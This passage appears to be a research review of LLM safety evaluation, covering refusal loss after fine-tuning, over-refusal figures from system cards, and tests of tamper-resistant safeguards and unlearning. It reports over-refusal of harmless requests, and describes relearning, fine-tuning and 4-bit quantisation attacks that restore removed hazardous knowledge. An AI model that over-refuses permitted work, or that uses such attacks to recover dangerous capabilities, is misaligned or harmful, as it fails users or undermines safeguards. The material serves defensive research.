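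A KL budget also depends on the reference model. After each round, Dai and colleagues replaced the reference model with the model they had just trained, so the penalty never measured the total drift from the original. The total can grow much faster than the sum of the rounds. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, KL is half the square of the distance between the means. Three shifts of 1 in the same direction have a KL of 0.5 each, which adds up to 1.5, but the KL between the final distribution and the original is 4.5.

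### Do poor settings explain lost safety?

Customers often fine-tune a chat model on their own harmless data after its refusal training, and earlier studies found that the model then answers more harmful requests. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of this increase. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and how many batches they combined into each update. They also tried keeping a running average of the model's weights.

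| Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Tuned settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Averaged weights | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |

Tuning the settings greatly reduced harmful answers to direct requests, and the instruction-following score on another test rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. But the tuned model also refused more harmless prompts, which that score did not reflect. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 210 harmless prompts, so each increase in refusals is uncertain, but refusals also rose in the two other models tested.

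The cutoff model roughly estimates how much of the improvement came from greater caution. A shift in the cutoff large enough to explain the extra refusals of harmless prompts would reduce harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 57.5% to about 50%, close to the 48.9% that Kim and colleagues measured. The same shift would reduce harmful answers to direct requests from 16% to only about 12%, but the measured rate fell to 4.6%. Better settings therefore seem to have preserved some real ability to recognise plainly harmful requests, but they may have done little more against jailbreak prompts than make the model refuse more often.

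Averaging the weights looks better, because harmful answers fell by 20 points on the jailbreak prompts with almost no increase in over-refusal. The update is

averaged weights ← η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

The explanation for this result is less convincing than the result itself. Kim and colleagues say that averaging retains the original model's knowledge of safety, but the formula as written can't preserve much of the original model. They give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another, and even with 0.25, the original weights would account for less than a millionth of the average after ten updates.

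Their other experiments support the idea that refusals are fragile. When they added random noise to the model's weights, it lost its refusals well before its utility fell much, so a user who checked only utility could miss the damage. The choice of data also mattered. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless dataset, the model gave no harmful answers on the main test. Bad settings can therefore explain much of the reported loss, but not all of it.

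### The cost in reasoning ability

Refusal training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on either 1,000 safety examples with a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, or 1,000 with a long chain of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

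| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The size of the loss depends on the reference model. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop from the model just before safety training, which is 31 points for training on short refusals and 7 for training on long reasoning. Compared with the model before reasoning training, the model trained on short refusals scores 8 points lower, and the one trained on long reasoning still scores almost 16 points higher.

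Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but their experiment can't establish that. The short examples teach the model to stop reasoning early as well as to refuse, and stopping early could by itself ruin its mathematics. Training on harmless examples with equally short reasoning would have separated the two effects. Short reasoning may not be the cause, however, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a later study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability.

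The settings may also have made the loss larger. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama 2. At that rate, Kim and colleagues' model went off course early and kept giving many harmful answers however long they trained it. The two studies used different models and data, so this is only a reason to repeat the experiment with a lower rate. Results from earlier epochs would also help, since most of the safety gain may have come before most of the damage.

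When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO, on the long examples, it lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. They didn't measure over-refusal, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the model with 0.8% harmful answers would refuse.

### What system cards report

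System cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety, often discuss both kinds of error. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes what looks like a lower cutoff in one area. On cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 did better on both kinds of error. Anthropic reports that it had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

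These rates apply to the system that the developer tested, which may not be the one people use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, explains that the two systems use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers that can block requests. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1 and says that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. An over-refusal rate for Mythos 5.1 therefore leaves out some of the refusals that a Fable 5.1 user will encounter. Developers can also change the classifiers without changing the model. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

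System prompts also affect these results. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports worse responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic says it largely dealt with by updating the website's system prompt. A company that builds a product on these models without that prompt may not get the improvement.

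The same card reports very low over-refusal on topics covered by Anthropic's usage policy, on user wellbeing and on bias. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These findings can both be correct because they cover different topics.

Outside testers also disagreed about how to score Fable 5's refusals, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. Artificial Analysis included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 was recorded in a separate log, so a tester who read only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

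## How long a robustness test runs

A refusal rate describes a model as its developer released it, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can train it further. A little extra training may undo the model's refusals or restore knowledge that the developer tried to remove. Researchers test for this by running such attacks themselves, and they have to decide when to stop, because a safeguard that survives a short attack may fail under a longer one.

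A "robust" safeguard is one that withstands attack up to a given amount of training data, training steps and attempts. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. For language models, testers usually count the training steps before a dangerous capability returns, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Ordinary refusal training withstands only a few steps.

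### Thousands of steps or hundreds

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented TAR, a method for preparing a model for these attacks. TAR simulates short attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the attacks fail. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper claimed that the trained model could resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

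Qi and colleagues reran three of the original paper's attacks on a TAR model that was supposed to lack knowledge of biological weapons. They measured its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The original paper reported roughly 25% after two of the attacks and 45% after the third. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, shuffling the training data differently each time. The best of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack, not far below the 70% the model scored before TAR. The original figures were within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate, but they didn't show how much accuracy varied between runs.

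An attacker can sensibly try several runs and keep the best one, because one success is enough. If a single attack works 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attacks will work 83% of the time. A developer who reported the best of several runs to make a safeguard look better would be introducing selection bias.

The other safeguard in the study, RepNoise, is meant to stop a chat model from relearning to answer harmful requests. Its original tests had no randomness because the code kept the training data in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the most successful attacks at two of the three learning rates left the model about as harmful as one without the safeguard. The same attack succeeded more consistently when run with different training software.

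Scores can change without extra training. An early TAR model scored about 25% in the standard question format, but above 45% when the questions were in its usual chat format and graders read its full answers.

The TAR paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks. Twenty were variations on one approach, and only two were of the most effective kind. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and those two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%, even though anyone who chose one of the two could recover most of the knowledge. An average may describe the risk from careless users, but the worst case matters more for determined attackers.

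Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed in a revised version that results vary at 1,000 steps. They traced the problem to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used only data orders already used in TAR's training. They also found forget-set text in their retain set. After they cleaned the retain set and trained new models, the weakness to the chat format disappeared. Qi and colleagues confirmed that improvement but found the new model overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

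The revised paper reports results for 500-step attacks, averaged over three seeds, and finds consistent resistance at that length to nearly all of them. The published abstract (2025) claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". The correction therefore lowered the number of steps claimed but did not change the method.

When TAR kept an attacked model's score on hazardous questions low, the model had also lost much of its ordinary ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving those abilities is the attacker's problem. But the low score may mean only that this particular attack broke the model. Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless text largely restored the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

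AutoAttack standardized many of these choices for image classifiers by providing a common set of attacks. Someone with a language model's weights can alter them in far more ways, so a fixed set of tests would cover less of the risk.

### A relearning test with twenty examples

Unlearning methods face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 14 unlearning methods to Llama 3 models of three sizes on TOFU. They briefly trained each unlearned model on twenty examples from the forget set, then asked it about the rest of the set. They scored recall from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answers. For the smallest model, average recall after this training was 0.41.

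That figure overstates how much knowledge came back, because the answers share stock phrases. One model replied that "the author's full name is not provided", which omits the name but matches the first five words of the correct answer. A retrained model given the same twenty examples would presumably show some overlap too, so its score would be a better baseline than zero.

To explain why so much returned, Yin and colleagues looked at how strongly each model still favoured the correct answer. Their measure takes the point in an answer where the model is least certain what comes next and computes

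margin = log(probability of the correct token) − log(probability of its strongest rival)

They average this over the forget set and subtract the retrained model's average. A positive gap means the unlearned model still leans further towards the correct answer than the retrained model, which was not trained on the forget set.

On the smallest model, the retrained model's average margin was −4.0, so the strongest rival was typically about 55 times as probable as the correct token. The 14 unlearned models had margins from −2.3 to −0.1, so the rival ranged from about 10 times as probable to barely more probable. Across all three sizes, the gap was positive in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had lost its general abilities.

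### Would longer unlearning have closed the gap?

Yin and colleagues argue that it would not. Most of the methods combine a forgetting loss with ordinary training on the retain set. In NPO and similar methods, the push to forget fades as the correct token becomes improbable. Training on the retain set pulls the other way, because the two sets share much of their wording. The run settles where the two cancel out:

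gradient of the forgetting loss + λ × gradient of the retain loss = 0

Here λ is the weight on the retain set. Further epochs do not move the model from this point, so a different stopping time would not help. If the correct token has probability p there, no other token can have more than 1 − p, so the margin is at least log(p/(1 − p)). As long as retain-set training keeps p from falling too far, the margin stays above the retrained model's.

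The argument is plausible for a run that has settled, but it assumes a limit on how far p can fall. For four of the 14 methods, including gradient difference, the push to forget does not fade, and Yin and colleagues assume this limit without deriving it. They confirmed from measured probabilities that the bound holds in 34 of the 42 cases. This shows that those checkpoints were above the retrained model's margin, but later ones might not be. Doubling the epochs in *Unlearning That Lasts* made most methods forget more, which suggests that many published runs also end before they settle. Stopping time can therefore explain some of the weakness, but probably not all.

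The gap may also be partly specific to TOFU. On MUSE's news articles, 11 of 13 methods had margins within 1.1 of the retrained model's, and some of those margins were presumably lower.

### Pushing past the gap

Yin and colleagues' remedy, margin calibration, is a short additional training run for a model that has already been through unlearning. It keeps the original method's loss and adds a penalty for each token of

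(1/κ) × log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_R)))

where m is the model's margin, m_R is the retrained model's margin on the same token and κ sets how sharply the penalty switches on. The push depends on the distance from the retrained model's margin, so it does not fade just because the token has become improbable. Another term keeps the model's predictions on general instructions close to the retrained model's.

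Average recall after the twenty-example test fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and it fell for all 14 methods. An attack designed to raise the margin did no better, at 0.15. But utility on TOFU fell by more than half, from 0.27 to 0.11, when both figures came from the same evaluation program. The larger fall, from 0.44 to 0.11, compares figures from different programs.

General knowledge declined less. On the two larger models, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.03 of its earlier level for 11 of the 14 methods. But some drops were severe. With JensUn, for example, the largest model's accuracy fell from 0.669 to 0.235, slightly worse than guessing.

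The method also overshoots. The experiments set κ to 5, so the new penalty has almost no effect once a token's margin is 1 below the retrained model's. Yet the average gap on the smallest model ended at −30.8, probably because the original loss keeps running and each update affects other tokens. Membership inference remained about as informative as before, because many of these models went from under-unlearning to over-unlearning.

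If the damage came from training for too long, stopping earlier should have reduced it. Yin and colleagues tested this on five methods. The table below shows three of them, with utility listed first in each cell, followed by recall after the relearning test.

| Margin calibration run | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.000, 0.201 | 0.138, 0.293 | 0.005, 0.239 |
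| 40 steps | 0.000, 0.029 | 0.130, 0.279 | 0.032, 0.035 |
| 80 steps (standard) | 0.109, 0.158 | 0.211, 0.246 | 0.179, 0.025 |
| Stop when the gap reaches −5 | 0.000, 0.272 | 0.236, 0.269 | 0.002, 0.216 |
| 80 steps, more weight on general instructions | 0.221, 0.049 | 0.198, 0.282 | 0.163, 0.187 |

Stopping early usually lowered utility. Across five methods and five earlier stopping points, utility beat the standard run in only nine of 25 cases, and never by much more than 0.05. Putting more weight on general instructions improved both scores for gradient difference, but made SimNPO much easier to reverse. Some results also fluctuate. For example, gradient difference's recall was 0.201 at 20 steps, 0.029 at 40 and 0.158 at 80. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but there is no sign in it that a better stopping time would recover most of the lost utility.

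### More than twenty examples

Yin and colleagues also varied the length of the relearning test, from one forget example to 100. With 100 examples, average recall across the 14 methods was 0.42 without margin calibration and 0.27 with it. Calibration reduced recall by 0.23 with twenty examples but by only 0.16 with 100, because recall rose in the calibrated models and barely changed in the others.

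The ranking of methods also depended on the test length. After margin calibration, RMU was the second most robust of the 14 methods with 50 examples, with a recall of 0.026, but the second least robust with 100, with a recall of 0.320. Without margin calibration, PDU had the lowest recall after one example but ranked eleventh after ten.

Both of those models had a utility of 0.000 before the test, and a few examples may not be enough to repair a ruined model. A short relearning test can therefore make such a model look robust.

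The paper also gives a mathematical bound on what an attacker can achieve. In simplified form,

gap after N steps ≤ starting gap + N × (largest possible rise per step) + a small constant

If a model's gap starts far enough below zero, it would stay below zero under any attack within that budget. But the bound is too loose to guarantee this for the models measured. For NPO after margin calibration, the gap started at −4.0, and the bound allows it to rise by 335. In the twenty-example test, the gap actually rose by 7.2, which would have taken it back above zero. Recall still fell from 0.35 to 0.25 with margin calibration, so the margin can't fully explain why calibration helps.

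### Knowledge that returns without training

An unlearned model can even fail a test that involves no further training. Developers often *quantise* a model, rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised models unlearned on MUSE. They report that, for methods that also train to preserve utility, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

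The explanation lies in how little those methods change the weights. In a simple scheme, the distance between neighbouring rounded values is

step = largest weight / 2^(bits − 1)

In the paper's example, the largest weight is 200, which gives a rounding step of 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, changing a weight by 1 during unlearning alters its rounded value 4% of the time at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. Most of the unlearning therefore disappears at 4 bits, and the rounded model closely resembles a rounded copy of the original. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference in the experiments, which fits this explanation.

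A strict utility threshold can make unlearning easier to reverse by rounding the weights. Researchers who want to preserve utility use low learning rates and train on the retain set, and both keep the weights close to their original values. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty reduced the score for reproducing passages from the Harry Potter books from 99.8 to 13.0, but 4-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. (Another table in the paper gives 23.8 before rounding, but the increase is large either way.) Rounding also raised utility from 33.7 to 51.3, almost exactly the level of the rounded original model. Plain gradient ascent stayed at zero on both scores because it had changed the model too much for rounding to undo.

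The 83% depends on the reference model. Averaging the paper's published scores for reproducing text and answering questions gives a recovery of 86% relative to the rounded original model, which has itself lost some knowledge, and about 62% relative to the original before rounding. The recovery is substantial by either measure, but the 83% is not the share of the original model's performance that returned.

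Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose using a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most closely linked to the forget set. With gradient difference on the books, this reduced the rounded model's score on forget-set questions from 33.7 to 4.8. But even before rounding, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. They describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings, so it is not yet a dependable way to preserve utility while making the unlearning survive rounding.

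### Measuring the delay

A single pass or fail depends on exactly when the tester looks. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose scoring the whole course of relearning. After K steps, their measure is approximately

delay = Σ (E_t − E*), summed from t = 0 to K

where E_t is the error on the forget set after t steps of relearning and E* is the error of a model fully trained on that set.

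Suppose two unlearned models have errors of 90% at the start and 10% after three steps, and E* is 10%. The first stays at 90% for two steps before it drops, while the second falls to 50% and then 30%. A test that measured error only at step three would rate them equal. Their delays are 240 and 140 percentage points, so the measure reflects that the first model's error stayed high for longer. Earlier studies often timed relearning in seconds, which also depends on the computer.

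The tester still has to choose K. Tran and Woo prove that the error from ending the sum early shrinks exponentially as K grows, but their proof assumes gradient descent on a convex loss, and neural network losses generally aren't convex. TAR's results held steady for about 500 steps and then began to vary, so a sum that ended before then would have missed the change.

A long delay isn't always a good result. The sum includes the error before relearning starts, so a ruined model begins with a high score. Tran and Woo try to make the delay as long as possible, which suits the removal of dangerous knowledge. If the aim is to imitate a retrained model, the target should be that model's own delay, since it would also need some steps to learn the material.

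## Comparing methods at equal utility

A ruined model can score well on a relearning test, so readers need to know how much utility each method has kept before they compare how much knowledge it has removed. If utility differs, researchers can bring the models to the same level before comparing forgetting. Wang and colleagues do this with a procedure called Unlearning with Control. Researchers can compare refusal training methods in the same way, at equal rates of over-refusal.

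### Unlearning with Control

The procedure measures both forgetting and utility by *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of an answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. For an answer of |y| tokens,

extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|

where k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model writes the remainder exactly. If the model can finish a 20-token answer after seeing the first five tokens, its extraction strength on that answer is 0.75. If it needs the whole answer, the score is 0. The average should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

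Wang and colleagues then blend the weights of the original and unlearned models:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

An α of 1 leaves the unlearned model unchanged, and an α of 0 restores the original. Values in between usually bring back some utility and some of the forgotten knowledge. For each method, the researchers look for the largest α at which the mixed model keeps more than a fraction τ of the original model's extraction strength on the retain set. They set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for the smaller Phi-1.5. The best method is then the one whose mixed model has the lowest extraction strength on the forget set.

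They search for α by repeatedly halving the range, trying 0.5 first, then 0.75 if that passes or 0.25 if it fails, and so on. Seven tries narrow α down to within 0.01. This works only if utility falls steadily as α rises, which it roughly did in their plots of four methods. They could instead have retuned each method until its utility matched the others', but they found the results too sensitive to the settings, and each attempt would have needed a new training run.

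### Rankings on TOFU

The table shows the extraction strength that remains for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's forget sets after this calibration. The last column uses paraphrased versions of the same data.

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split | 10%, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 | 0.310 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.242 |
| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 | 0.120 |
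| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 | 0.124 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 | 0.344 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 | 0.124 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 | 0.320 |

On the 10% split, gradient difference left 0.098 and NPO left 0.370. Wang and colleagues conclude that older methods based on gradient ascent are still promising if researchers tune them properly and also train on the retain set.

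Calibration can settle comparisons that are unclear from the raw scores. Before mixing, gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 0.031 on the 10% forget set and 0.269 on the retain set, while NPO scored 0.162 and 0.694, so gradient ascent with the penalty had forgotten more but also kept less of the retain set. After mixing, their retain scores were almost identical (0.7765 and 0.7769), and NPO had forgotten less. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on both sets before mixing, and most of its forgetting disappeared once mixing restored the model's utility.

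The ranking changes from column to column, however. NPO beats gradient difference on the 5% split, and the two are almost level on the paraphrased 10% data. On Phi-1.5, NPO also beats gradient difference on the 10% split, with 0.350 left against 0.494, but its mixed model kept less of the retain set, so the two were not at equal utility.

### How well the calibration works

With Llama-2-7B on the 10% split, retain scores after calibration ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, although none should have been below 0.745. Across the three splits, 7 of the 18 mixed models fell below that threshold. The published pseudocode may explain this, because it returns the last α it tested even if that value did not meet the threshold. This problem does not affect the comparison between gradient difference and NPO, because their retain scores on the 10% split differ by only 0.0002.

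That comparison is much more sensitive to the weight on retain-set training. Gradient difference left 0.098 with a weight of 2, but 0.293 with a weight of 1 and 0.318 with a weight of 4. NPO left 0.321 with its best weight. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 2 for gradient difference on every split and both models, so they didn't choose it for this one result, but most of the method's lead depends on it. On the 5% split, a weight of 4 would have reduced gradient difference's score from 0.339 to 0.090, slightly better than NPO's 0.110. The reversal between the two splits may therefore be mostly due to luck in individual runs.

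The ranking also depends on τ. Wang and colleagues say it does not, but it does in their own figures for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split.

| Method | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.701 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.330 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.549 |
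| NPO with KL penalty | 0.189 | 0.281 | 0.116 |
| RMU | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.400 |

Gradient ascent is third at the two lower values of τ and last at 0.9, while NPO moves from fourth to second. NPO's mixed model at 0.9 had forgotten more and kept more than its model at 0.6. That should not happen if the scores change steadily with α, so the NPO models may differ in something besides τ. At 0.6, NPO also kept 0.64 on the retain set, while the other methods kept 0.47 to 0.49. Mixing can restore lost utility, but it can't lower the utility of a method that has kept more than the threshold requires.

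Calibration does not remove the effect of the stopping point either. Wang and colleagues varied the number of epochs for gradient ascent with a KL penalty and calibrated each model. The five-epoch figures below come from their main comparison, which may have differed in other settings.

| Epochs | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.023 | 0.321 |
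| 3 | 0.103 | 0.005 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |

The best run length was five epochs on the 1% split, three or four on the 5% split and one on the 10% split. Mixing only produces models on a straight line between the original model and the final one, but an earlier checkpoint may lie off that line and be better than any model on it.

The mixed model also differs from the model the developer trained. Mixing multiplies every weight change by α, so with an α of 0.3 the model keeps only 30% of each change. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is most likely to erase small changes, so the training may be easier to reverse in a mixed model. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use mixing in practice, even to rescue plain gradient ascent. A developer who did so would need to repeat the relearning and rounding tests on the mixed model.

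### Testing the metrics

Unlearning with Control uses a single metric, extraction strength, so its rankings are only as good as that metric. Wang and colleagues chose it after comparing five metrics on models unlearned in different ways. They scored each model before and after four attacks: prompts designed to get around refusals, reading answers from the model's middle layers, brief retraining on the forget set, and replacing 5% of the tokens in the target text. They argue that a good metric's scores after an attack should be close to a linear function of its scores before the attack, which would leave the order of the models unchanged. Extraction strength came closest to this overall, mainly because it did better under retraining and when they read the middle layers.

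A metric that gave every model nearly the same score would look very stable, so it could pass that test without measuring knowledge. Dorna and colleagues therefore added a test of *faithfulness*. They trained 30 models on data that included the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar data without them. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a random model from the first group higher than a random one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

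They also tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric did not count as unlearned. A metric loses points if its score rises after 4-bit rounding, which adds no knowledge. For relearning, it earns

min(1, rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score)

If both models train on the forget set for one epoch and the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, the metric is scored 0.5. A faster rise suggests that the unlearned model still had knowledge that the metric had not detected. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

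| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact token matches | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (modified) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength ranked first of 12 metrics. Two groups have thus reached the same conclusion with different tests, although both used TOFU. Extraction strength had a relearning score of 0.68, so even the best of these metrics often misses knowledge that comes back quickly.

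A more basic weakness of extraction strength is that it counts only exact wording. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tuned their methods on TOFU using extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set. Two methods scored almost the same, at 0.712 and 0.717. They then paraphrased the questions, had GPT-5.4-mini judge the answers, and calculated the percentage forgotten minus the percentage lost on the retain set. The same two methods scored 35.4 and 78.1. The model trained with the first method had learned to avoid the original sentences but could often still give the information in other words.

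### Tuning on a combined score

Dorna and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues' use of a single metric ignores privacy and does not penalise over-unlearning. It also leaves out some aspects of utility, such as whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the forgotten subject. Their own comparison tunes each method separately and keeps the setting with the highest harmonic mean of two scores,

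2MU/(M + U)

Here M is a forgetting score that combines four metrics, including extraction strength, and U is a utility score that includes fluency. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The final ranking adds a privacy score, but Dorna and colleagues leave privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires a retrained model, which developers don't normally have.

The tuning score and the final ranking use different criteria. The retrained model has an M of only 0.31 and a U of 0.99, so its tuning score would be 0.47, far below gradient difference's 0.87. Tuning therefore favours settings that make a model forget far more than retraining would, which may be why gradient difference came last once the ranking included privacy. One of its rejected settings might have ranked higher. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of setting can greatly change the ranking, and that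 researchers haven't settled which metrics they may use for tuning and which they should reserve for the final comparison.

Their paper says every method had 27 tuning trials, but the published lists of settings allow 27 combinations for only five of the eight methods. They allow 24 for SimNPO and 20 each for gradient difference and one of the "I don't know" methods. These gaps are small, but the full lists are still useful.

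Tuning can change how a method ranks. RMU came last of six in Wang and colleagues' calibrated results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% split, and second of eight in Dorna and colleagues' final ranking. It came third of nine in the main TOFU comparison by Yüce and colleagues, who started an automated search from each method's recommended settings. They attribute RMU's strong result to adequate tuning, which they say earlier studies often lacked. The three studies also used different models and scores, so tuning may not fully explain the differences in rank.

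### Trade-off curves

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, define the trade-off curve in terms of dominance. One model *dominates* another if its loss is no higher on the retain set and no lower on the forget set, and it is strictly better on at least one of them. The curve consists of the models that no other model dominates. To trace one for gradient difference, they trained models to minimise

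c × retain-set loss − (1 − c) × forget-set loss

for different values of c between 0 and 1. At 0 this is plain gradient ascent, and at 1 it is ordinary training on the retain set.

In theory, every c strictly between 0 and 1 gives a point on the best possible curve, but only if training reaches the minimum of this formula. Bu and colleagues note that training may not reach it. A minimum may not exist, because the forget-set loss can grow without limit. Each point on a real curve therefore still depends on when the run stopped.

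Researchers can also draw a curve from the checkpoints of a single run, which needs more testing but no more training. If they publish every checkpoint's scores, as *ShadowBench* did for one model, readers can apply their own utility threshold.

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* plots utility against unlearning quality for three language models, with a line marking the original model's utility and stars marking the dominating points. The paper's method extends the curve beyond what six earlier methods reached. If one method's curve is better at every level of utility, readers can prefer that method without agreeing on how to weigh the two goals.

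Bu and colleagues point out, however, that a model may be on the curve even if it remembers both the forget set and the retain set perfectly, since no model can do better on the retain set. Selection bias affects curves too, and it favours methods with more plotted models.

### Distance to the retrained model

When the aim is to imitate retraining, researchers can measure how far each model is from the retrained one. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, do this on MUSE. They treat a model's scores as coordinates and compute

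distance = 100% × (unlearned to retrained) / (original to retrained)

so the original model is always at 100% and a perfect match is at 0%.

Suppose the coordinates are MUSE's scores for forget-set questions and for utility on the news articles. The retrained model is at (33.1, 55.0) and the original at (63.9, 55.2). Gradient ascent, at (0, 0), would have a distance of 208%, about twice as far from the retrained model as the original is. A model at (10, 55) would have a distance of 75%, even though it has forgotten more than the retrained model and has the same utility.

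That penalty makes sense for some uses. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that wants a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis, to test how the model would have judged risks beforehand. If people at the time would have put the chance of a recession at 20%, an over-unlearned model might put it lower, and the test would be misleading.

The formula also gives one point of utility the same weight as one point on the forget-set questions, so a model that matches the retrained model's forgetting exactly but loses 31 points of utility is as far from the retrained model as the original model is.

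Merchant and Levy's own method steers the large model's output without changing its weights, using the difference between the predictions of two small models, only one of which was trained on the forget set. Researchers can draw a whole trade-off curve by changing the strength of the steering, with no further training. But on TOFU, the small model that was not trained on the forget set is itself a retrained model. Other methods don't have this advantage, and comparing them at equal utility doesn't correct for it.

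### When the curves cross

In Wang and colleagues' test of τ, the curves for gradient ascent and "I don't know" training cross, so the curves alone don't show which method is better overall. At a τ of 0.4, gradient ascent had forgotten more and also kept more of its performance on the retain set. At 0.9, "I don't know" training was better on both counts. Gradient ascent is therefore the better choice for someone willing to lose more than half of the retain-set performance, but "I don't know" training is better for someone willing to lose only a tenth.

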